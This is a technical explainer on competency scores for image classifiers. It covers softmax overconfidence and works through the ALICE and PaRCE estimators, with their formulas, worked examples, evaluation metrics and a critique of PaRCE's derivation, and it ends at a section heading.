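# Estimating when an image classifier will be unreliable: competency scores and how they behave under brightness, contrast, noise and pixelation changes

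## What a competency score estimates

An image classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list, such as the speed limits on German road signs. A competency score is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the assigned label is correct. A competency estimator computes this score from only the image and the classifier, because the true label isn't available once the classifier is in use. Classifiers already output a number that looks like this probability, but it is often much too high, especially for images unlike those in the training set.

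Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *PaRCE*, trained a classifier on speed-limit signs and then brightened the test photographs by factors of up to five. Suppose one such photograph shows an 80 sign so overexposed that the left-hand strokes of the 8 have washed out. The 8 now looks like a 3, and the classifier labels the sign "30" with a probability of 0.98. This photograph is invented, but such damage is common. Overexposure can saturate the regions of a sign that matter for recognition, according to *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019), and in the *CURE-TSR* (2017) tests severe exposure changes lowered the accuracy of every baseline sign classifier by at least 27%.

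The 0.98 matters because other software acts on it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes an in-car sign reader that locks in a sign's label once enough recent video frames agree and their average confidence passes a threshold. If the classifier made the same confident error in frame after frame, the sign reader would lock in the wrong label.

### From features to a confidence figure

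A neural network classifier first condenses the image into a list of numbers, its features. (ViT-B/16, a widely used network, has 768 of them at its last stage before the output.) A final layer multiplies the features by learned weights and adds a constant, which yields one number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

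The classifier outputs the label with the largest probability, and that probability is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP.

The exponential turns a modest lead in logits into a large lead in probability. Suppose the classifier chooses among seven speed limits and, for the overexposed sign, assigns a logit of 8 to "30", 4 to "80" and 1 to each of the other five. The lead of four becomes odds of about 55 to 1 over the runner-up, and the MSP is 0.978. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed much of the false confidence they saw to this steepness. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91%.

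Training also pushes networks toward overconfidence. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the true label. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a network can keep lowering this loss after it classifies nearly every training image correctly, by raising its top probabilities. Doubling all seven logits above keeps the labels in the same order but raises the top probability from 0.978 to 0.9997. If the top label is correct, the loss on that training image falls from 0.023 to 0.0003. Larger networks have more capacity to do this, and Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, though they did not claim to have shown the cause.

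The MSP is still useful for ranking predictions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that wrong answers had an average MSP of 80%, which is far too high if read as a probability of being right. But a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time.

The MSP discards much of what the network computes. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, observe that a single number can respond to small changes in the features along only one direction. In ViT-B/16, the features can therefore shift slightly in the other 767 of 768 dimensions with no first-order effect on the MSP. This means an image's features can drift away from those of the training images without changing the MSP. The direction differs from image to image, so the result holds only locally, and it does not prove that the other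 dimensions contain useful information about errors.

### Where errors come from

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training images, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. OOD images can differ from the training set in two ways, usually called covariate shift and semantic shift. Covariate shift changes an image's appearance but preserves its label. The overexposed 80 sign is an example, since its correct label is still on the classifier's list. Semantic shift introduces a new class, such as the 20 km/h sign that Pohland and Tomlin kept out of training and used as a test. The list has no correct label for that sign, so every possible output is wrong.

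A shift in the inputs is only one reason for a classifier to be wrong. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, the paper that introduced the ALICE estimator, count three:

- **Data uncertainty** comes from overlap between the classes themselves. A classifier that must call everything red or blue will be unsure about purple however well it has learned.
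- **Model uncertainty** comes from a poor fit between the classifier and the task. To produce it on purpose, Rajendran and LeVine deleted 95% of the training images for five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Softmax scores then did badly at picking out the correct predictions in those five classes.
- **Distributional uncertainty** comes from a mismatch between training and test images. Here they mixed photographs of house numbers into the test set of a classifier that had learned only the CIFAR-10 classes, which are animals and vehicles.

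A single error can have more than one of these causes. Overexposure is a distributional problem, but a 3 and an 8 also look alike in good light, and a better classifier might have identified the digit correctly. Rajendran and LeVine argue that an estimate of competency has to account for all three causes, though they do not claim to separate them cleanly.

### The definition

Rajendran and LeVine wanted a definition that could cover more than right and wrong labels. They start from an error function E, which compares the true label f(x) of an image x with the classifier's output f̂(x) and returns zero or something larger. The user chooses a tolerance δ. The classifier's δ-competency on x is then

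P( E(f(x), f̂(x)) < δ | x, f̂ )

or in words, the probability that the error stays below the tolerance, given this image and this classifier. A second number, the risk threshold ε, turns the probability into a verdict: the classifier is δ-ε competent on x if the probability exceeds ε. (Their own word is "competence"; Pohland and Tomlin took the idea over as "competency".)

The simplest error function is 0-1 error, which is 0 if the predicted label is right and 1 if it is wrong. Take any δ strictly between 0 and 1. The only error below δ is then 0, so the condition "E < δ" means exactly "the label is right", and the definition shrinks to

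competency(x) = P( predicted label = true label | x )

Pohland and Tomlin adopt this version, and it is the one meant wherever the word appears without a δ.

Other error functions are stricter. With cross-entropy error, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label, a tolerance of 0.2 requires the classifier to give that label a probability of at least about 0.82. A correct prediction of "80" with a probability of 0.5 would meet the tolerance under 0-1 error but not under cross-entropy error. Rajendran and LeVine set the error to infinity when the true class is missing from the classifier's list of classes, so competency on the 20 km/h sign is zero at any tolerance.

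The score for a single photograph is a probability because the true label is unknown when someone needs the score, even though the classifier's label is either right or wrong. The wrong label on the overexposed 80 sign would therefore not make a score of 0.3 a mistake. One can only check such a score by collecting many images that scored around 0.3 and seeing whether about 30% of their labels were right.

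### Unusual, wrong, or probably right

Much of the confusion in this field comes from conflating three questions: whether an image is unusual, whether the classifier's prediction is wrong, and how likely the prediction is to be right. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) complain that researchers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection typically say they want to catch a classifier's errors, but then test whether their methods catch outliers, regardless of whether the classifier got them right.

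The paper's running example is a classifier that tells apes from bears. If it correctly labels an ape of a breed absent from the training set, a detector of unusual images should flag the image, but a detector of errors should not. If it labels a familiar kind of bear in ordinary light as an ape, the prediction is wrong, but a method would score better on the standard out-of-distribution (OOD) test by not flagging it, because the image is not unusual.

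A competency estimator can give each image a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. It might reasonably give 0.7 to the unfamiliar ape and 0.95 to the familiar bear. A score of 0.95 allows for five errors in a hundred, and the error on the bear would be one of them.

The MSP is poor evidence of whether an image is unusual, because it measures uncertainty about which label to choose. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes, show several objects. Classifiers are uncertain about these photographs even though they are plainly in-distribution, and uncertainty scores could barely distinguish them from OOD images. Pictures of striped textures belong to none of the thousand classes, but the classifier was as confident about them as about in-distribution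 images.

Under covariate shift, there is also no clear point at which an image becomes "unusual", and Jaeger and colleagues call the choice of that point highly subjective. No particular brightness factor marks where a road sign stops being in-distribution, but the predicted label is either right or wrong at every brightness. Any estimator that uses an in-distribution probability therefore needs a convention for what that probability refers to.

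### The bound behind the estimators

Competency as defined is hard to estimate directly, since the training images say little about how the classifier will do on images of some other kind. Both ALICE and PaRCE get round this with the same piece of probability. Write C for "the predicted label is correct" and D for "the image is in-distribution". The image is either in-distribution or not, so

P(C | x) = P(C | x, D) · P(D | x) + P(C | x, not D) · P(not D | x)

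The last product cannot be negative. Drop it, and what is left is a lower bound:

P(C | x) ≥ P(C | x, D) · P(D | x)

Competency is at least the probability that the label is correct given that the image is in-distribution, multiplied by the probability that the image is in-distribution. PaRCE estimates the first probability with the classifier's maximum softmax probability (MSP), while ALICE fits a separate classifier to the features. For the second, ALICE uses distances between features, and PaRCE uses the error of a network trained to reconstruct the image.

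The bound leaves out every correct answer on an OOD image. Rajendran and LeVine defend this as caution. Because they have only in-distribution data to learn from, they would rather call a competent model incompetent than the reverse. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar assumption into a scoring rule. It sets one threshold for whether an image is ID and another for whether the predicted label is correct, and it counts every OOD image that passes both as a failure.

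For new classes the assumption introduces no error, because a classifier can't correctly label a sign that is missing from its list, so the discarded term is zero. For altered images, the assumption can put the bound far below the actual competency. When *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) examined a shift from dark to bright photographs of ten kinds of German traffic sign, baseline classifiers still reached about 50% accuracy. If an altered image has a 0.4 probability of being in-distribution and, if it is, a 0.9 chance of a correct label, the bound is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. With 50% accuracy on out-of-distribution images, the discarded term is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so the actual competency is 0.66.

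The inequality also holds only for the true probabilities, and an estimator uses estimates of them. For the overexposed sign with an MSP of 0.98, an estimated ID probability of 0.95 gives a score of 0.93. If the classifier misreads most signs in that condition, this score is not a lower bound on the probability that the classifier is correct. A score on an altered image can therefore be too low because of the discarded term or too high because one of the factors is inflated. With the MSP near one, the score's accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the ID probability falls when it should.

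### Measuring a score

Calibration is agreement between a score and the observed frequency of correct predictions. In an example from Guo and colleagues, 80 of every 100 predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct. The word also refers to the adjustment that produces this agreement.

The other common measures compare the scores of two groups of images, such as those the classifier labelled correctly and those it got wrong:

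- **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random member of the group that ought to score higher does so. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
- **FPR at 95% TPR** (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of good images that a threshold flags by mistake when it is set to catch 95% of the bad ones. Lower is better.
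- **KS distance** (after Kolmogorov and Smirnov) is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two groups' scores. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for no overlap.

AUROC, FPR and KS distance can disagree sharply. On the speed-limit signs, Pohland and Tomlin found that the plain MSP separated correct from incorrect predictions well by all three measures, with an AUROC of 0.97, an FPR of 0.10 and a KS distance of 0.86. On simulated pictures of the lunar surface, the AUROC was still 0.91 and the KS distance 0.72, but the FPR was 1.00. This is probably because more than 5% of the errors had an MSP of almost one, so a threshold high enough to catch 95% of the errors also flagged all the correct predictions.

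All three measures depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't test calibration. For example, squaring every score would turn a well-calibrated 0.8 into 0.64 but leave all three measures unchanged.

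## Scores from distances between image features (ALICE)

ALICE estimates both factors of the bound from the classifier's features. An image that resembles the training images should produce features close to theirs, so ALICE can use distance as a proxy for the ID probability.

The features can come from any layer of the network. Rajendran and LeVine used the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. A peer reviewer of their draft called this choice "very suspicious" and asked for a justification. A plausible justification is that the predicted label depends on the image only through these features. But training also tends to make the network discard information that doesn't help it distinguish the classes, which could include evidence that a photograph is damaged.

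### Distance to a class

ALICE first groups the training images by the label the classifier predicts for them, then fits a Gaussian to the features of each group. In many dimensions a Gaussian is a bell-shaped cloud. It has a centre μ_c, the average feature vector for class c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance from an image's features h to the centre of class c is

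d_c(x) = √[ (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) ]

The inverse covariance matrix gives more weight to differences in directions where the class varies little. Suppose there are only two features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. An image one unit above average on both features fits this correlation, and its distance is 1.05. An image one unit above average on the first feature and one unit below on the second does not fit it, and its distance is 3.16. The Euclidean distance from the centre is 1.41 for both images.

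Many detectors use a single covariance matrix for all classes, as in the formula in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025). One reason is that each class may have too few images for its own matrix. A covariance matrix for 512 features has no inverse if it is estimated from fewer than 513 images, and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, has only 500 training images per class.

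*Mahalanobis++* (2025) tests the two assumptions behind this distance, that each class's features follow a Gaussian and that all classes share the same covariance. Real features violate them, most clearly in the length (norm) of the feature vector. Norms vary strongly between and within classes, in ways that samples from the fitted Gaussians do not reproduce. A familiar image can therefore have a large distance because its feature vector is unusually long or short, which makes OOD detection worse. To correct for this, the paper rescales every feature vector to length one before fitting the Gaussians, and does the same to each test image.

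### From distances to a score

The meaning of a distance of 3.16 depends on the number of features, and the distance is not a probability, so ALICE converts each distance into a survival value, which is the share of a reference set of distances that are at least as large. If 60% of the reference distances to class c are at least as large as the image's distance to c, the survival value is 0.6. ALICE computes this value for every class and uses the largest as its estimate of the ID probability, so an image only has to look typical of one class to score high.

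This factor ignores which label the classifier chose, but it still depends on the classifier, because the distances are between features that this classifier computed. Another network would produce different distances for the same images. A reviewer of the ALICE draft was therefore only partly right to object that the method evaluates the data rather than the model, and that any other model could use it equally well. Still, distance alone can predict errors poorly. When Pohland and Tomlin scored the speed-limit signs only by Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions was 0.66, compared with 0.97 for the MSP.

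The second factor supplies the missing information about the label. ALICE fits a logistic regression that predicts the class label from the features. This "transfer classifier" has the same form as the network's final layer, a weighted sum for each class followed by a softmax, but ALICE trains it separately. It outputs a probability p̂(c | x, D) for each class c, given that the image is in-distribution.

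To handle error functions other than right and wrong, ALICE goes through the classes one at a time and asks what the error would be if that class were the true one. An indicator, written 1[…], equals 1 if this error is below δ and 0 otherwise. The full score is

ALICE(x) = max_c S_c(x) × Σ_c 1[ E(c, f̂(x)) < δ ] · p̂(c | x, D)

where S_c is the survival value for class c. The errors in the sum are hypothetical, so ALICE doesn't need the true label to compute them.

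With 0-1 error, only the predicted label satisfies the indicator's condition, so the sum reduces to the transfer classifier's probability for that label. If the largest survival value is 0.6 and that probability is 0.9, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

With cross-entropy error, the indicator depends on the classifier's own confidence. A tolerance of 0.2 sets the cutoff at a probability of 0.82, so a prediction with an MSP of 0.7 scores zero, however certain the transfer classifier is. A tolerance of 1 lowers the cutoff to 0.37. If the classifier then gave 0.5 to "80" and 0.4 to "30", both classes would pass the cutoff, and ALICE would add the transfer classifier's probabilities for them.

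The transfer classifier can also disagree with the network. Suppose the network labels a sign "30", while the transfer classifier gives 0.7 to "80" and 0.2 to "30". Under 0-1 error, the second factor is then 0.2. ALICE can therefore detect a network whose features are good but whose final layer is badly trained. If this happens often, it may be better to use the transfer classifier's labels instead. ALICE can't help much if the features themselves don't distinguish an 8 from a 3, since both classifiers depend on them.

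### What the ID factor measures

The ID factor is the weaker part of the ALICE score. The calculations below follow from the published formulas but are not in Rajendran and LeVine's paper.

A survival value is the probability that a reference image would lie at least as far out as this one. The bound requires the probability that this image is in-distribution, which also depends on how common OOD images are and how their distances are distributed. Suppose that 5% of in-distribution images and 80% of OOD images have a survival value of 0.05 or less. ALICE would give an image the same survival value however common OOD images were, but the probability that an image in this range is in-distribution would be 0.86 if 1% of images were OOD, 0.36 if 10% were, and 0.007 if 90% were.

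The choice of reference distances matters even more, and the wording of the ALICE paper leaves it open. To get the survival value for class c, one could compare the image with images of class c only, or with images of every class. Take ten classes of equal size, and suppose that every image of a class lies closer to its centre than any image of the other nine. The two readings then give very different values for the same image:

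| Position of the image relative to its nearest class | Reference distances from that class only | Reference distances from all ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Closer than half of the class's own images | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Farther than 90% of the class's own images | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Farther than all of the class's own images, closer than all others | 0.00 | 0.90 |

Under the first reading, ordinary images get values spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. A classifier that is right on 95% of such images would get an average competency score of roughly 0.5, far below its accuracy. Under the second reading, ordinary images get values between 0.9 and 1, which is much closer to what an ID probability should be. But an image that lies outside everything the classifier saw for that class can still get 0.9, or 0.99 if there are a hundred classes.

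Suppose the features of the overexposed 80 sign lie farther from the centre of the "30" class than those of any "30" training image, but closer than those of training images of the other six speed limits. With seven classes of equal size, the ID factor would be 0 under the first reading and 0.86 under the second. If the transfer classifier gives "30" a probability of 0.98, the competency score is 0 or 0.84, respectively. If overexposure instead moves the features to the middle of the "30" class, both readings give a high score, because distances between these features cannot show the damage.

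The two readings can rank images differently. Suppose image A is farther out than 70% of its class and has a class probability of 0.99, while image B is farther out than 20% and has a class probability of 0.6. A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.48 under the first reading, but A scores 0.92 and B scores 0.59 under the second. The choice of reading therefore affects AUROC too.

The average ID factor over a holdout set indicates which reading an implementation of ALICE follows. With ten balanced, well-separated classes, the average should be near 0.5 under the first reading and near 0.95 under the second.

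An average far below 0.5 would suggest another problem, that the reference distances come from the same images used to fit the Gaussians. A Gaussian fits those images better than new ones. If the 512 features were exactly Gaussian and each class had its own covariance matrix estimated from 5,000 images, the average squared distance would be about 512 for the fitted images and about 571 for new images of the same class. The squared distances of the fitted images have a standard deviation of only about 30, so a typical new image would lie farther out than roughly 97% of them. Under the first reading, it would get a survival value of about 0.03 although nothing is wrong with it. Taking the reference distances from holdout images removes this bias, and sharing one covariance matrix across classes makes it much smaller.

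### How ALICE did in experiments

Rajendran and LeVine mostly tested whether ALICE ranks competent predictions above incompetent ones, using average precision. They sorted the predictions from highest score to lowest, calculated at each competent prediction the share of predictions so far that were competent, and averaged those shares. If the first and third of three predictions are competent, the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. Competency depends on the tolerance δ, so they averaged the result over a range of tolerances to get the mean average precision.

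The experiments tested ALICE against the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the Trust Score, which compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. They varied one source of uncertainty at a time.

ALICE was tested for model uncertainty on networks trained too little or too much, including VGG16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100. It predicted competency better than the rival scores. For the under-trained networks, this is probably because the transfer classifier can make better use of the features than a final layer whose training stopped early. The result for the over-trained networks is harder to explain. A network that has memorised its training images usually separates their features almost perfectly, and a logistic regression fitted to those features can also become overconfident unless something keeps its weights small.

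A reviewer of the draft noted that the results table left out the under-trained, over-trained or well-trained versions of some models, and asked why. Without them, it is hard to tell how much of ALICE's advantage depends on the kind of bad training and how much on the choice of network.

The experiment with depleted CIFAR-10 classes cut five classes from 5,000 training images each to 250. ALICE again did better than softmax at identifying which predictions were competent. All the test images were in-distribution, so the ID factor had no out-of-distribution images to detect. It could still have helped by giving lower values to images far from the few remaining training examples.

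The gap between ALICE and softmax was largest in the tests of distributional uncertainty, which mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with house numbers from a dataset called SVHN. When 90% of the images were house numbers, ALICE reached a mean average precision of 0.868, against 0.458 for softmax. Softmax still did far better than a random ordering, which would have scored about 0.1 or less. No prediction on a house number can be competent, so at most a tenth of the predictions were competent.

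This is good evidence that ALICE can rank images of entirely foreign objects low. However, this version of the task is easy because house numbers, although in colour, look little like animals and vehicles. The draft's reviewers had seen an even easier version, which paired grey handwritten digits with colour photographs from CIFAR-100. One reviewer called the results "alarmingly good", took them as a sign of a poor design, and suggested testing CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

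Another reviewer considered these experiments a rudimentary proof of concept, but credited Rajendran and LeVine with saying so and limiting their claims. The reviewer was less satisfied with the evidence on calibration, which consisted of histograms comparing scores with outcomes at various tolerances.

Rajendran and LeVine did not test ALICE on images with altered brightness, altered contrast, added noise or pixelation. Their result on house numbers doesn't carry over to such images, because every house number had a competency of zero, so a lower ID factor always improved the score. On a slightly dimmed photograph that the classifier still labels correctly, a lower ID factor would make the score worse.

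### A version that is differentiable in the pixels

Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, kept the structure of ALICE but replaced the survival values. They compute the Mahalanobis distance to each class and feed all these distances into a logistic regression, which outputs the ID probability:

p̂_D(x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−b − w_1·d_1(x) − … − w_K·d_K(x))]

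The weights w and the constant b come from training, and K is the number of classes. ALICE then multiplies p̂_D by a calibrated transfer classifier's probability for the predicted label.

This change makes the score differentiable with respect to the input image. A survival value computed by counting reference distances changes in steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The logistic regression output varies smoothly, so one can trace a change in the score back through the distances and features to individual pixels. Pohland and Tomlin used this to find the regions of an image responsible for a low score.

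The regression has a weakness that ALICE's maximum avoids, though this too follows from the formula and is not a finding of the paper. Suppose two class centres are 10 units apart, and two ordinary images lie on the line between them, each 1 unit from its own centre. Their distances to the two classes are (1, 9) and (9, 1). An image halfway between the centres has distances (5, 5), the average of the other two, so its weighted sum is also the average of theirs. Whatever weights the regression learns, it can't give this image a lower ID probability than both ordinary images. An 80 sign whose 8 has half turned into a 3 might well fall near such a midpoint. The full score could still drop, because the transfer classifier would probably give the two labels similar probabilities.

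Adding more classes doesn't remove the problem as long as a larger distance never raises the ID probability. A point halfway between two images is no farther from any centre than the average of the two images' distances to that centre, so its ID probability is always at least the lower of theirs. Under ALICE's first reading, however, an image far from every class has a low survival value for each class, so the maximum is also low.

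A logistic regression also needs examples of both outcomes, and Pohland and Tomlin do not state which images served as the negative, out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. The choice of images determines which departures from the training data the regression learns to detect. Weights fitted to pictures of unfamiliar objects, for example, may not suit overexposed signs. The proportion of OOD examples also builds in an assumption about how common OOD images are. Suppose the regression was trained on equal numbers of both kinds, and a new image gets an ID probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If each kind of image has the same distribution of distances in use as in training, but nine of every ten images are OOD, the odds fall to 1 to 1 and the correct probability is 0.5. If only one image in a hundred is OOD, the correct probability is about 0.999.

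Pohland and Tomlin tested this score on unfamiliar objects, an unseen speed limit and unexplored parts of a park. They left properties of the whole image, such as brightness, to future work.

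## Scores from an autoencoder's reconstruction error (PaRCE)

PaRCE (probabilistic and reconstruction-based competency estimation) uses reconstruction error where ALICE uses distances. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses the image and then reconstructs it, and a poor reconstruction lowers the score. Pohland and Tomlin released the method in December 2024 and revised the paper in July 2025.

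### From an image to a reconstruction loss

The second network is an autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the image into a short list of numbers called the latent code. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the image from that code. Training adjusts both halves to make the copy as close to the original as possible. The usual measure of the difference is the mean squared error:

ℓ(x) = [ (x_1 − x̂_1)² + … + (x_n − x̂_n)² ] / n

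Here x_j is a pixel value in the image, x̂_j is the corresponding value in the copy, and n is the number of values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and every value in the copy is off by 0.1, the loss is 0.01.

The latent code normally has far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, so the network has to rely on regularities in its training images. For example, every German speed-limit sign has a red ring, so the code can leave out the ring and describe the digits, the tilt and the light. A decoder trained only on images of lunar soil, sky and shadows can't reconstruct an astronaut well, so PaRCE treats a high loss as a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

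Pohland and Tomlin give the encoder the same architecture as the classifier and make the decoder its inverse. They argue that this connects the loss to the classifier, because if the classifier's features represent an image well, the autoencoder should reconstruct it well. The connection is weak if the two networks share an architecture but not weights, since the autoencoder learns to preserve pixels and the classifier learns to separate classes. A well-trained classifier and a badly trained one with the same architecture could then use the same autoencoder and get the same loss for every image, so their scores would differ only because of their softmax outputs.

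The loss also counts every pixel, including those that don't matter for the label. An image of a legible 80 sign in front of an unusual mural could have a high loss even though the classifier labels it correctly.

### The score

A loss of 0.012 means little by itself, because some scenes are easier to copy than others. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) lists the difficulty of calibrating such errors among the known limitations of reconstruction methods. PaRCE addresses it by comparing the loss with the losses of holdout images, class by class. The ID factor for class c is

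q_c(x) = 1 − Φ( [ℓ(x) − 2μ_c] / σ_c − z )

and the full score is

PaRCE(x) = p̂_ĉ(x) × Σ_c p̂_c(x) · q_c(x)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ĉ is the label the classifier predicts, so p̂_ĉ(x) is the MSP.
- p̂_c(x) is the softmax probability of class c.
- ℓ(x) is the image's reconstruction loss.
- μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the losses of the holdout images in class c.
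- Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, so Φ(t) is the share of its values below t.
- z is one number for all classes, which Pohland and Tomlin choose so that the average score on the holdout set matches the classifier's accuracy there.

The true class is unknown, so PaRCE estimates the ID probability by averaging the ID factors of all classes, each weighted by its softmax probability. A single autoencoder gives one loss per image, and PaRCE compares this loss with each class's own mean and standard deviation.

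Because the weighted average can't exceed one, the score can't exceed the MSP. PaRCE can therefore correct an overconfident classifier but not an underconfident one. When the MSP is close to one, nearly all the weight falls on the predicted class, so the score is close to that class's ID factor.

An invented example with two classes shows how the formula behaves. Both classes have a mean loss of 0.010, but the standard deviation is 0.002 for the first and 0.004 for the second, and z is −3. An image has a loss of 0.010, the average for both classes. For the first class, the expression inside Φ is (0.010 − 0.020)/0.002 + 3 = −2, so the ID factor is 0.98. For the second, it is (0.010 − 0.020)/0.004 + 3 = 0.5, so the ID factor is 0.31. If the classifier gives 0.9 to the first class and 0.1 to the second, the score is 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.31) = 0.82. If these probabilities are swapped,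 the score is 0.34, even though the loss is the same.

### The class mean enters twice

The explanation is the 2 in front of μ_c, which comes from the derivation in the paper's appendix. The derivation starts from the reasonable idea that an image should count as in-distribution if its loss is among the lowest N% for its class. For Gaussian losses, the cutoff is μ_c + zσ_c, where z depends on N and is 1.645 when N is 95.

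Pohland and Tomlin then turn this cutoff into a probability. They write L_c for the loss of a random image of class c and set

q_c(x) = P( L_c > ℓ(x) − (μ_c + zσ_c) )

The right-hand side of the inequality is the amount by which the image's loss exceeds the cutoff, and it already contains one subtraction of μ_c. The left-hand side is a complete loss, with a mean of μ_c. To evaluate the probability with Φ, one has to subtract the mean of L_c and divide by σ_c, which subtracts μ_c a second time:

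q_c(x) = 1 − Φ( [ℓ(x) − μ_c − zσ_c − μ_c] / σ_c ) = 1 − Φ( [ℓ(x) − 2μ_c] / σ_c − z )

The algebra is correct, but the first line compares a whole loss with an excess over a cutoff. An image at the cutoff has an excess of zero, and almost every loss is greater than zero, so the image's ID factor is close to 1. The factor falls to one half only when the loss reaches 2μ_c + zσ_c. With a mean of 0.010, a standard deviation of 0.002 and N at 95, the cutoff is 0.0133, but the factor doesn't fall to one half until the loss reaches 0.0233, more than six standard deviations above the mean.

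Replacing L_c with its deviation from the mean, L_c − μ_c, would give the formula that the idea seems to call for:

q_c(x) = 1 − Φ( [ℓ(x) − μ_c] / σ_c − z )

This version equals one half exactly at the cutoff. The printed formula is equivalent to it with z replaced by z + μ_c/σ_c. If the ratio μ_c/σ_c is the same for every class, fitting z to the holdout set compensates for the extra mean, although the fitted z no longer corresponds to the lowest N% of losses. If the ratio varies, no single z can compensate for every class. In the example above, the ratios are 5 and 2.5, so a shared z of −3 acts like a z of 2 for the first class and −0.5 for the second.

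With a z of −3, ordinary images of the two classes would have an average ID factor of about 0.64, which suits only a rather inaccurate classifier. Raising the average to 0.95 would require a z of about −0.7, but the problem would then appear in images with unusually high losses. An image whose loss is three standard deviations above its class mean would have an ID factor of 0.90 in the first class and 0.12 in the second, although the two losses are equally unusual. These figures follow from the printed formula and are not results from the paper.

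The doubled mean appears in both the December 2024 version of the paper and the July 2025 revision. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024), a companion paper on steering a rover, gives the same derivation and lists a fixed N of 95. With that setting, an image would keep most of its ID factor until its loss had more than doubled. Yet most images of unfamiliar objects in that paper scored below 0.3. Either these objects raised the loss a great deal, or the program subtracts the mean only once.

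The code is public, and a test with z set to 0 and a loss equal to the class mean distinguishes the two versions. The version with one mean returns an ID factor of 0.5, while the printed formula returns almost 1 for any class whose mean loss is several times its standard deviation.

### Gaussian losses and two readings of the softmax

PaRCE summarises each class's losses by a mean and a standard deviation, which is enough only if the losses are Gaussian. Losses can't be negative, and a few hard images can give them a long upper tail. A lognormal distribution with a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.004 has such a tail. If a class's losses followed it, about 1.3% of ordinary images would have a loss above 0.022, compared with 0.13% for a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation. PaRCE would then give a very low ID factor to roughly nine times as many ordinary images as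 expected under the Gaussian. Fitting z can correct the average score but not the shape of the distribution. One could avoid the Gaussian assumption by ranking each loss among the holdout losses, but the estimate would be coarse in the tail, where there are few images.

The ID factor also rises whenever the loss falls, even if the loss is already far below anything in the holdout set. A blank grey image might be very easy to reconstruct and so get an ID factor near 1. Dimming or pixelating a photograph can also make it easier to reconstruct.

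The derivation also uses the softmax outputs in two incompatible ways. Pohland and Tomlin first argue that a classifier learns only from its training data, so its outputs are probabilities given that the image is in-distribution. This interpretation justifies using the MSP as the first factor of the bound. They then treat the same outputs as probabilities that hold for any image, in-distribution or not, in order to average the ID factors over the classes.

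The difference can be large. Suppose the classifier gives the overexposed sign 0.98 for "30" and 0.02 for "80", and that one of the two is right. Suppose also that 90% of the 30 signs that look like this are in-distribution, but only 1% of the 80 signs are, because an 80 has to be badly overexposed to look this way. PaRCE's average would be 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.88. But if the softmax outputs hold only for in-distribution images, Bayes' rule gives an ID probability of

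1 / (0.98/0.9 + 0.02/0.01) = 0.32

and the probability that the sign is really a 30 is only 0.35. The PaRCE score would be 0.98 × 0.88 = 0.86, far above the actual competency it is meant to bound from below. In this example the ID probabilities for each class are exact, so the error comes entirely from the weights. For a 20 sign, neither reading works, because the weights add up to one over labels that are all wrong.

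Jörg Martin (2025), of Germany's national metrology institute, raised a more basic objection in a public review of the first version. Martin pointed out that, in the paper's notation, the true label and the predicted label are both fixed once the image is given. Nothing random remains, so it is unclear what the probability that the labels agree means. Martin called the formulas "ambiguous, if not flawed" and for that reason declined to judge the score.

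The objection applies to the notation more than to the idea. Several photographs that look the same could show different signs, and the probability can then mean the share of them that the classifier labels correctly. The ID probability must similarly be read as the share of identical-looking images that come from the training source. That share depends on how common OOD images are, which PaRCE, like ALICE, doesn't estimate. The ID factor is therefore better understood as a measure of how ordinary the loss is, rescaled so that the average score matches the accuracy on clean images.

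### When unfamiliar images are easy to copy

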